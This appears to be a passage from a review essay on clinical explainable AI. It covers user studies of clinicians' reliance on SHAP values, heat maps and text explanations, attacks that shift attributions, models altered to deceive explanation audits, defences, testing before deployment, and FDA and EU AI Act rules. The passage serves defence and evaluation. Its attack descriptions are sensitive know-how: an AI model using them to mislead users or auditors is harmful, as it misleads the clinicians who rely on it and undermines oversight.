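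Other answers from the same interviews suggest the opposite. Twelve participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own reasoning, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. A senior nurse said that physiological readings are useful but length of stay adds little, because everyone knows that long stays bring complications. The alerts in both scenarios were also correct, whereas clinicians in practice can't know in advance whether an alert is correct. People may also be more patient with an odd explanation in an interview than during a night shift when the tool has already raised several false alarms.

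A large randomised study led by Sarah Jabbour, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested what clinicians do rather than what they say. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Without a model's help, they were right 73% of the time.

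The researchers then added predictions, some from models they had deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased predictions lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the heat maps' benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they had no clear benefit, but a moderate one could not be ruled out.

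These heat maps were faithful and showed the bad reasons behind bad predictions, but most of the harm from those predictions remained. This makes the first sepsis case seem less likely, since clinicians who overlook an absurd reason will not dismiss a correct alert because of it. The second case seems more likely, because the same clinicians will also accept wrong alerts, whatever reason comes with them.

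How far this applies to SHAP is uncertain. Jabbour pointed out when the study appeared that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, and a highlighted collarbone on an X-ray looks suspicious only after they interpret it. A list with "Age" at the top gives them the same information in a word. Clinicians might therefore notice an irrelevant feature more often in a list than on a heat map, which would help them when the model is biased but hurt them when a harmless input shift puts an odd feature first.

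### When the advice and the explanation disagree

Wrong advice and wrong explanations usually come together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) separated them by rating each independently. The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

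For 20 of the X-rays, the participants saw only the suggestion. For the others, they also saw a heat map, a sentence or two of text, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, and the researchers split the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half. The radiologists were judging whether an explanation was right about the X-ray, so it could score badly and still describe the model accurately.

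The table shows the main changes in participants' accuracy compared with seeing no explanation. Kayser and colleagues combined the two situations in which the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, and also combined the two in which it did not.

| Advice | Explanation | Example | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More correct | Pneumonia, with sound evidence | +6.3 with text and heat map (combined with the next row) |
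| Wrong | Less correct | A collapsed area of lung, with poor evidence | +6.3 with text and heat map (combined with the row above) |
| Right | Less correct | Inhaled food or fluid, with poor evidence | −4.9 with heat map (combined with the next row) |
| Wrong | More correct | Bleeding in the lungs, with plausible evidence | −4.9 with heat map (combined with the row above); −10.1 with text |

The paper gives the 6.3-point gain as 4.3 points elsewhere. Showing text and heat map together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points when the explanation and the advice did not match, although this loss fell just short of statistical significance. Across all cases, accuracy was about the same with all four displays because the gains and losses cancelled out.

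An attack that changes the explanation of a correct prediction creates the situation in the third row. Participants who saw text did 6.6 points better there than those who saw heat maps and 5.7 points better than those who saw both, because they agreed with the suggestion despite the poor evidence. The same readiness to agree explains the loss of 10.1 points in the last row, where the text was plausible but the suggestion was wrong.

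Participants took 36 seconds per X-ray with no explanation and 43 seconds with text and heat map together, but whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on the time. Their preferences also did not match their performance. They liked the text best, and guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chooses a display by asking staff which is most useful could easily choose the one that leads them to accept more errors.

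These effects are modest, and some were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The gain from showing text and heat map together when the explanation matched the advice remained significant. In the University of Michigan study, biased predictions without any explanation reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the mismatched heat maps did here. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that a wrong prediction is usually more dangerous than a wrong explanation.

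### Experience, and who decides first

If experienced doctors reliably recognise bad explanations, a shifted SHAP explanation matters mainly for trainees. A study of skin disease provides some evidence that they do. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the methods in detail.

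In the study, 623 members of the public looked at photographs of moles and tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Another 153 participants, all primary care physicians, had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Each person saw 12 images with a model's prediction, either on its own or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a large language model. The predictions were right about 80% of the time.

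Members of the public followed the model whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, the written explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The explanations rarely contained made-up details. For one harmless but irregular mole, the model wrongly predicted melanoma, and the explanation correctly described the two halves as not matching. This was poor evidence of melanoma because harmless irregular moles often look like that too.

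Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. The likely reason, according to the study's lead author, Orson Xu, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against it, whereas non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion (quoted in Zewe's account of the study for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

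The physicians may have resisted wrong suggestions less than it appears. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. The accuracy score also doesn't change when a physician follows bad advice by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one.

The study's other measure has a similar problem. It classes participants as deferential if they never got a case right when the model got it wrong. Given two or three such cases, a physician with average unaided accuracy who ignored the model completely would still get them all wrong about 70% to 80% of the time, and so would count as deferential. The comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing because they did the same task. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher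 among the students, although this too may partly reflect knowledge rather than deference.

Some participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the prediction, and others saw the prediction first. Seeing a prediction with a written explanation first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. With 153 physicians spread over eight groups, that amounts to about four people, so the evidence is weak. The finding is relevant to SHAP because doctors often see a ranked list on a status board before they see the patient. In the second sepsis case, a doctor who had already examined the woman and suspected a clot would be in a better position to reject a plausible-looking reason.

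### What SHAP does to acceptance

The studies so far that measured accuracy used images and text. Most studies that showed clinicians SHAP values measured acceptance, trust or confidence instead.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made each decision twice, before and after they saw the system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation of them. The study measured the weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moved from the first decision toward the system's recommendation, as a share of the distance between the two.

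Among senior staff, the average weight was 0.34 for the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with both SHAP values and the clinical interpretation. For example, a senior surgeon who first ordered two units of blood when the system recommended four would revise the order to about 2.7, 3.1 and 3.5 units, respectively. For residents, the averages were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. In the surgical departments, the differences were small and could have been due to chance.

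Clinicians who receive SHAP values tend to move closer to the advice, and they move further when an interpretation in clinical language is added. This is good only if the advice is right, which a measure of how far clinicians move does not take into account. The interpretation also adds a risk when SHAP values shift. If software writes a fluent paragraph about whichever feature ranks first, clinicians will read a confident explanation based on that feature even when a second feature is nearly tied with it.

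In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that recommended either hospital or home for patients with COVID-19. Clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases, but only 50% of its predictions were correct. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong ones (36 of the 50 in every 100 cases). *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the published paper from the project, had only ten participants and warns against generalising. The project also had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show how much of this compliance the explanations caused.

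Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions for real sepsis cases, with a model's advice on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. Some displays explained the advice, one of them with a chart of SHAP values. The explanations made the clinicians more confident in the model and in their own decisions but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with the advice. Some clinicians ignored the model throughout, and some relied on it in every case. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and a fourth group "negotiated", for example by following one part of a recommendation and adjusting or delaying another.

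Partial agreement may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. If a doctor gives half the recommended fluid, the weight of advice counts this as partial agreement, but a yes-or-no measure misses it. The studies also used different tasks. Experts often disagree about how to treat sepsis and have good reason to keep to their own judgement. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations made no significant difference to professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding. SHAP values evidently influence some clinical decisions, but they may not influence every clinician who sees them.

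### Where explanations helped

Several studies found benefits. In the University of Michigan study, the normal model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points alone and 4.4 points with heat maps. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations also helped people who screened patients for strep throat remotely. In the skin study, written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without the model.

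Sometimes most of the gain in clinicians' accuracy comes from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The physicians in the skin study gained most from the prediction alone, though its advantage over the written explanations was not significant either.

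When people accept correct advice more often, they may simply be agreeing more often with any advice. The strep throat study tested only correct advice, so it could not show whether its explanations would also have led people to accept errors. It would be better evidence of improved judgement if people agreed more with correct advice and less with wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues came closest to finding this when they combined text and heat maps. They also found that participants who correctly rejected a suggestion rated its heat map as more useful when the heat map was less correct, so a nonsensical heat map had helped them notice the error.

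A nonsensical heat map is a useful warning only if it tends to come with a wrong prediction. If small changes in the record can produce an odd top feature just as easily when the prediction is right, clinicians can no longer use odd explanations as a warning and may learn to ignore them.

### Attributions that someone has altered

No published study appears to have presented clinicians with SHAP values that an attack had shifted. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) noted that researchers had hardly studied how such attacks affect users' trust.

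The closest experiment tested members of the public. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recruited American online workers for four tasks. In two of them, participants used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other two, they judged whether short texts were biased or toxic. Participants saw a model's prediction and how much each feature contributed to it, much like a SHAP chart.

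Li and Yin first recorded how people responded to genuine and randomly altered explanations, and trained a small neural network to predict their decisions. They then searched for contributions that, according to this network, would push people towards a target answer. In the income task, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. The model's predictions stayed the same, and the altered contributions still had to sum to a total in the same direction as the prediction.

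As intended, the altered explanations widened the gap in false positives between men and women in the income task, and between black and white defendants in the reoffending task. Both gaps were significantly wider than among people who saw genuine SHAP values or those of LIME, a similar method. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. This suggests that they noticed nothing odd, although the researchers did not ask anyone to pick out the false explanations. When Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people towards the answer most likely to be correct, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

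Li and Yin could write any contributions they liked, as long as the total had the right sign. An attacker who can only change a patient's record has much less freedom, because genuine SHAP values must add up to a fixed total and each one has to follow from the model and the record. The participants also had no training in the tasks and no patient to examine. The study shows that attributions alone can change decisions while the prediction stays fixed, but it probably overstates how much a shifted SHAP explanation would change a doctor's decisions.

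Baniecki and Biecek report that users trust a model less when sensitive information appears in its explanation. If a hospital model used ethnicity but its explanation credited a correlated feature instead, users might therefore trust the model more.

The studies that bear most directly on shifted SHAP values differ in who took part, what they saw and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Outcome |
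|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | 30 clinicians | SHAP | Correct reading of the values |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | 63 clinicians | SHAP, with or without interpretation | Movement towards the advice |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 24 clinicians | SHAP and other displays | Agreement and confidence |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 clinicians | Ranked factors from two methods | Stated views |
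| University of Michigan | 457 clinicians | Heat maps | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | Heat maps and text | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians, 623 lay people | Heat maps, similar images and text | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Li and Yin | Online workers | SHAP, LIME and altered attributions | Bias and accuracy of decisions |

The findings about agreement probably apply best to SHAP, because people followed wrong advice with several kinds of explanation and in quite different tasks. The effect sizes apply less well, because a SHAP list differs from both text explanations and heat maps. It names its features in words, as text does, but makes no argument. The clinician can also check each reading against the patient's chart, which isn't possible with a heat map.

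The X-ray study still gives a rough idea of scale. Accuracy there fell by 4.9 percentage points with mismatched heat maps. Suppose a shifted top feature raises the share of correct alerts that clinicians dismiss by the same amount. If the top feature changes for 6% of patients, as it did between two ordinary runs on the diabetes data, clinicians would dismiss about three more of every 1,000 correct alerts. At 43%, the rate found on the consumer-credit data, they would dismiss about 21 more. Three more missed cases would matter for sepsis, but might not for some other diseases.

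To measure directly whether shifted explanations lead to more dismissals, researchers could show clinicians correct alerts with either the original list or a shifted one. Detecting a rise in dismissals from 20% to 25% with 80% power would take about 1,100 judgements of each version. If each clinician judged ten alerts of each kind, the study would need at least 110 clinicians, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, but studies of explanations with clinicians typically have fewer than 25 participants.

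## Defences, testing and legal requirements

Until someone runs such a study, hospitals have to protect explanations without knowing how much harm a shifted explanation does. Karikari compared two defences on the diabetes, heart disease and stroke models. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked records with their correct labels, stopped every tested attack on all three. Winsorisation, which clips each input to a fixed range before the model sees it, stopped only those attacks on the logistic regressions that pushed readings to their limits. It failed completely against the random forest attack, which made small changes to many readings.

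### Clipping extreme values

If a standardised reading is normally distributed, its 1st and 99th percentiles are −2.33 and 2.33. The table shows how clipping at these values affects three attacks on the diabetes model, assuming the clinic acts on a risk above 50%.

| Change to the record | Original risk | Risk after the change | Risk with clipping | Top feature with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
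| Glucose from 2.0 to 3.0 (BMI −0.7, age 0.2) | 41% | 61% | 48% | Glucose, as before |
| Glucose from 1.0 to 0.9, BMI from 0.9 to 0.8 | 53% | 49% | 49% | Glucose, as before |
| Glucose from 1.0 to 0.94, BMI from 0.9 to 0.96 | 53% | 53% | 53% | BMI instead of glucose |

In the top row, clipping cuts the false glucose reading from 3.0 to 2.33, which brings the risk back below the threshold. In the other rows, every altered reading is near the middle of its range, so clipping changes nothing. A forest is especially vulnerable to such changes because a reading only has to cross a cut-off, and most cut-offs are far from the extremes. Clipping also treats each reading separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

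Winsorisation needs no retraining, and it limits the damage from gross typing errors, such as a glucose of 1,300 instead of 130. But it also clips extreme readings that are real. If a model has 22 independent inputs and clips 2% of the readings for each, about 36% of patients will have at least one reading altered. In intensive care, these may include the sickest patients. The screen may also show the measured value next to a SHAP value calculated from the clipped one.

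### Training on attacked records

Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters *θ* to minimise the error on the worst plausible version of each record:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in P(x)} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *y* is the patient's true outcome and *ℓ* is the error. In practice, developers attack the current model, add the altered records to the training data with their correct outcomes, retrain, and often repeat the cycle.

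For a logistic regression, the inner maximum is reached by moving each feature *j* by its full allowance *ε*<sub>j</sub> in the harmful direction. This shifts the log-odds by the sum of *ε*<sub>j</sub>|*w*<sub>j</sub>|, where *w*<sub>j</sub> is the feature's weight. With the earlier limits of 0.2 standard deviations for glucose, 0.1 for BMI and none for age, the diabetes model's log-odds can shift by up to 0.24. Training therefore penalises weight on features that are easy to change, and the model may come to rely more on age. That makes the model harder to attack, but it may also make it less responsive to real changes in a patient's health.

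The same formula limits what we can conclude from Karikari's result. A shift of 0.24 can move any patient with a risk between 44% and 56% across the 50% threshold. About 7% of patients fall in this range if the three inputs are independent and normally distributed. Retraining can narrow the range, but a logistic regression eliminates it only if the mutable features have zero weight. A model that stops every tested attack may therefore still be vulnerable to others. The test is also much easier to pass if it only replays altered records that worked on the old model than if the attacker searches again after the retraining.

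Rajhans and Khawarev found a smaller benefit on computer-security data. They trained a neural network on data in which 20% of the examples had been attacked, with each feature altered by up to 0.05 standard deviations. This raised the network's robustness score by about 0.08 to 0.12 but lowered its accuracy on unaltered records by 2% to 4%. On the phishing data, the original network had an accuracy of 0.86 without an attack and a robustness score of 0.61 under the stronger of two attacks, so retraining recovered less than half of the loss. Rajhans and Khawarev also note that stronger attacks later showed many early defences to be superficial, much as Square Attack revealed the weakness of their own boosted trees.

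Adversarial training can also leave the explanation unprotected, because its formula penalises only wrong predictions. Swapping the diabetes patient's glucose and BMI readings doesn't change the prediction, so it adds nothing to the error. To train against such swaps, developers would have to add a penalty for shifts in the SHAP values, which means recalculating those values throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* calls adversarial training the most effective defence in many domains, but notes that even the ordinary version takes a lot of computation.

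### Smoother models

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights during training. A neural network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input, and smaller weights reduce that product. By the theorem on marginal removal, a smaller constant lowers the limit on how far SHAP values can move. Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay to rate wines from tabular measurements and to recognise handwritten digits. With every removal method they used, Shapley values moved less in response to altered inputs in the networks trained with more weight decay.

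However, they measured how far explanations move, and a clinician reading a ranked list sees the order of the features. Suppose weight decay shrinks all three weights in the diabetes model by a quarter. The SHAP values for glucose and BMI fall from 0.80 and 0.72 to 0.60 and 0.54, and swapping the two readings now moves each value by 0.06 instead of 0.08. But the gap between the values shrinks in the same proportion, so BMI overtakes glucose at the same readings as before. If the base value stays at −1.5, the predicted risk also falls from 53% to 43%, so too much weight decay can understate the risk of high-risk patients.

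Weight decay can help more when a network's output bends sharply in a few places, because it may flatten those bends without shrinking every effect equally. It does not apply to ordinary decision trees. Averaging more trees or requiring more patients in each leaf may make the jumps in a tree model's output smaller but won't remove them.

### Combining explanations

An attacker who can distort one explanation method may fail to distort another at the same time. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value and tested this combination against the altered models that behave differently on artificial records. LIME makes noisy copies of a record and fits a simple linear model to the prediction model's outputs for them, giving more weight to copies close to the original.

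On criminal-justice data, the combination kept explanation accuracy above 0.8 until the altered model's detector of artificial records reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then degraded gradually. SHAP alone began to fail at an F1 score of about 0.5. The test conditions favoured the combination, because the researchers used detectors built for LIME or SHAP and left a detector designed for the combination to future work.

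Multiplication also discards information. Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, and two negative values multiply to a positive one. The products also no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. Multiplying doesn't prevent the swap in the diabetes model either. If LIME returns roughly the model's weights, the products for glucose and BMI are about 0.64 and 0.58, and exchanging the readings reverses their order.

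Averaging SHAP values over several versions of a model is safer, because the averages are exactly the SHAP values of the averaged model if all versions use the same background data. The original diabetes model gave glucose a SHAP value of 0.80 and BMI 0.72, while the retrained model gave glucose 0.76 and BMI 0.765. The averages are 0.78 for glucose and 0.74 for BMI. Averaging reduces the variation from retraining, but a new glucose reading still changes the averages. The hospital must also use the averaged prediction, or the explanation will describe a model the hospital doesn't use.

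### Conditional removal

Conditional removal protects against altered models. Lin and colleagues proved that for two models *f* and *f′* and the same patient,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;\max_{z}|f(z)-f'(z)|$$

Under marginal removal, *z* ranges over every possible input, including impossible patients, while conditional removal restricts it to realistic records. Under conditional removal, if an altered model gives every realistic patient the same prediction as the original, the right side is zero and the SHAP values must be identical. A developer therefore cannot change them by altering only how the model treats artificial records. Simulations with logistic regressions that differed little on realistic data confirmed this advantage of conditional removal.

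Conditional removal makes explanations more sensitive to changes in the record, as in the example with correlated glucose and BMI. It is therefore better suited to an auditor who distrusts a vendor's model than to a ward where the main worry is measurement error. It is also harder to carry out, because the guarantee assumes that the software uses the true conditional distributions, which Lin and colleagues describe as complex and error-prone to estimate.

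### Detecting attacked records

Watson and Al Moubayed tried to detect altered records by their unusual SHAP values. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-III), records of 110,300 patients from the Henan-Renmin dataset, and chest X-rays. On the intensive-care records, the LAVA attack cut a mortality model's accuracy from 81% to 43%.

One of their detectors was a small neural network trained on the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked records. Another used a variational autoencoder, trained to compress and reconstruct the SHAP values of genuine records only, on the assumption that it would reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly. A separate classifier then used the reconstruction error to decide whether a record was genuine. The table compares these detectors with an older one based on the model's internal activity. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would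 score about 50%.

| Detector | Intensive-care records | Henan-Renmin records | X-rays, attack used in training | X-rays, different attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on SHAP values | 77% | 81% | 99% to 100% | 46% to 58% |
| Autoencoder on SHAP values | 66% | 53% | 85% to 88% | 86% to 88% |
| Older detector | 67% | 67% | 83% to 84% | 66% to 72% |

The study's main figures, 77% for health records and 88% for X-rays, come from different detectors. The network that reached 77% was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, and its X-ray version performed at roughly chance level on a different kind of attack. The autoencoder could detect a new attack on X-rays, but it did no better than the older method on patient records. Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the difficulty with patient records partly to LAVA, which changes SHAP values less than the image attacks do.

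Even 77% would be too low for routine use. If a detector correctly classified 77% of altered records and 77% of genuine ones, and one record in 1,000 were altered, then among 10,000 records it would catch about eight of the ten altered ones and raise nearly 2,300 false alarms. On the X-rays, the autoencoder-based detectors' errors fell disproportionately on patients with an enlarged heart, who made up 29% of the dataset but 40% of the errors.

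These results date from 2021 and concern attacks on the prediction. An attacker could also try to keep the SHAP values looking normal, and Watson and Al Moubayed proposed testing such an attack in future work. For patient records, simple cross-checks between related values may be more useful. At Göttingen, for example, urea levels revealed the false dialysis entries.

### Deferring unstable predictions

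Software can also flag predictions that clinicians should treat with caution. Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, add random noise to a record and measure how stable the prediction and the feature attributions are. They combine the two measures to label each prediction "accept", "accept with caution" or "defer to a clinician".

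Adejumobi and Adeniya tested the method on predictions of death in hospital, using critical-care records from MIMIC-IV. They compared three models on 13,074 patients and measured stability on 1,000 of them. With logistic regression, predictions with more stable explanations were more often correct. With XGBoost, some wrong predictions also had stable explanations. With the neural network, unstable explanations did not consistently accompany errors. They conclude that a stable explanation does not always indicate a reliable prediction.

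A likely reason for the XGBoost result is that a tree's output is constant between cut-offs, even when it is wrong. A hospital that accepted every stable prediction from such a model would therefore accept some confident errors.

Combining the two measures can also hide what is wrong. The diabetes patient with SHAP values of 0.80 and 0.72 and the patient with values of 1.20 and 0.32 have the same 53% risk. If repeat readings vary by 0.1 standard deviations, each patient's risk has about a 14% chance of falling below 50%. But the top feature changes in 24% of repeats for the first patient and almost never for the second. With a single "caution" label, a doctor would not know whether to doubt the risk or only the order of the reasons. Every deferral also takes staff time, so a hospital would have to count how many patients are referred under each rule.

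### Explanations with formal guarantees

An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's readings that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other readings are, and that would lose this guarantee if any reading were dropped. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) use these sets to check whether models for breast cancer, heart disease and mental health rely on critical symptoms, which are those that are enough for a clinician to make a diagnosis. If a set without the critical symptom also guarantees the decision, they count the model's reasoning as misaligned with the clinician's.

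Under the original sepsis rule, a lactate of 2.1 guarantees an output of 1, so lactate alone is a valid explanation however much creatinine varies. This is a stronger claim than a SHAP value provides, but it holds only while lactate stays at 2.1. In the repeat sample, lactate is 2.0 and creatinine is 1.6, so the explanation is creatinine alone. When both readings are above their cut-offs, either one is a valid explanation, and the software must show one or list both.

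The guarantee can also make an explanation uninformative. For the diabetes patient at 53%, a low enough value for any one of the three inputs would bring the risk below 50%, so the explanation has to include all three and doesn't rank them. Finding these sets can take a lot of computing for large forests and networks.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) develops certifiably robust attributions for the random subspace method, in which a model combines predictions made from random subsets of the input. Such a guarantee covers only input changes within a stated limit, so a hospital would need to check that ordinary measurement error falls within that limit.

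### Simple models

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly, such as a logistic regression with a few inputs or a points chart. Anyone can recalculate the risk by hand, and the weights stay the same for every patient. The model's SHAP values under marginal removal need no random sampling of feature subsets and don't depend on how the model scores impossible combinations of inputs.

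The simple model's explanations can still shift with each new reading, and features with nearly equal contributions can change order, as in the diabetes example. But in log-odds the shift is proportional to the change in the reading, so staff can calculate which changes would alter the ranking. They can also show the weights and readings without ranking them. The simple model may be less accurate if the disease depends on interactions it leaves out. A hospital can measure any loss of accuracy on its own patients before choosing a model.

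### A test before deployment

A hospital could test a model's explanations with the same records it uses to check the model's accuracy. About 1,000 local patients would be enough to start with. If the top feature changed for 10% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Public data are a poor substitute. Gibson, White and colleagues identified two large datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that have no clear origin but are widely used in peer-reviewed prediction research (*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*).

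The test should start with repeated SHAP runs on unaltered records, using new random seeds and background samples, to measure how much the explanations vary when the records stay the same. If the hospital expects to retrain the model, the test should also include retrained versions.

Next, the team would draw plausible repeat readings for each patient from the known measurement error and normal day-to-day variation. It would keep age fixed, recalculate linked values such as BMI, and run the model 100 times per patient. It would then record how often each patient's top feature changed, and how often it changed while the predicted risk moved by no more than one percentage point.

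The team would then deliberately search within the same limits for the worst case. For a tree model, they should use at least two kinds of search, including one that tries the model's cut-offs directly, because a gradient-based search can miss them. The results for the diabetes model show why the team should report random and deliberate changes separately. These results assume independent, normally distributed readings and count reversals of glucose and BMI.

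| Test | What varies | Patients whose glucose and BMI change order |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | A new background sample of 100 patients | About 3% on average |
| Random repeat readings | Both readings, by 0.1 standard deviations | About 3% on average |
| Deliberate search with the risk held fixed | Glucose by up to 0.2 and BMI by up to 0.1 standard deviations | About 11% |

The hospital should set its acceptable rates before it sees the results. It should report the results separately for patients near the alert threshold, where an explanation is most likely to affect a decision, and repeat the test after each model update or change to the record system.

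Testing also needs to check that a stable explanation still depends on the model, because a display that keeps showing the same reasons after the model's parameters are randomised is useless. Lin and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, step by step, and compared the explanations before and after. On the wine data, explanations from removal-based methods such as SHAP lost their resemblance to the originals faster than explanations from two gradient-based methods.

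The results can also improve the screen. For the diabetes patient, the gap between glucose and BMI is 0.08, and its standard deviation across repeat readings is 0.11. The screen could treat two features as tied when their gap is less than twice its standard deviation, and show "glucose and BMI, about equal". About 15% of patients in this model would have such a tie. On the surgical ward, this display would have shown fast breathing and length of stay together after either set of readings, so the doctor would have seen the sign of infection both times.

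*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a fuller display for doctors, called an explanation card. Each feature has a plot with the patient's SHAP value in red and those of similar patients in blue. Dotted lines show the largest and smallest change in the prediction if that feature varies. In one example the lines are far enough apart to show doctors that the SHAP values are a poor guide to how the prediction would respond. The card is a lot to read during a busy shift, so it may suit people checking a model better than people answering an alert.

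Either display needs testing with clinicians. *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial and review, found that only a minority of papers reported validation with clinicians. It proposes technical checks as a minimum, then measuring clinicians' accuracy, speed and confidence, and finally measuring actual use and patient outcomes.

### FDA guidance

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA gives its current interpretation in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

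According to the National Law Review, developers should meet this condition by describing the intended users, inputs, data quality, methods, validation and limitations in plain language. The output should also include information specific to the patient. A list of SHAP values could provide some of that information, but the condition sets no standard for how stable the list must be. Stability arguably matters, because if a repeat pulse count can change the first reason listed, a professional who sees only one list can't properly review the basis for the alert.

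According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how quickly the user must decide and how automated the software is. Software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, is therefore less likely to qualify for the exemption than software for planning a discharge.

For software that does count as a device, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what developers should submit for review. It has sections on the user interface, validation, performance monitoring and cybersecurity, and an appendix on designing for transparency. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but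 does not require it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires them to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, including measures that help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

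An attack on the prediction clearly falls under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. An attack that changes only the explanation is a harder case, because the prediction may still be correct. A regulator could instead argue that a list of leading features that changes with every blood sample breaches Article 13, which requires that users can interpret the output, but the Act sets no numerical limit on such changes. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a patient's leading features are nearly tied, naming only one could mislead.

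Most of these duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplifications that keep the main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments as mostly cosmetic and argues that they only bought time.

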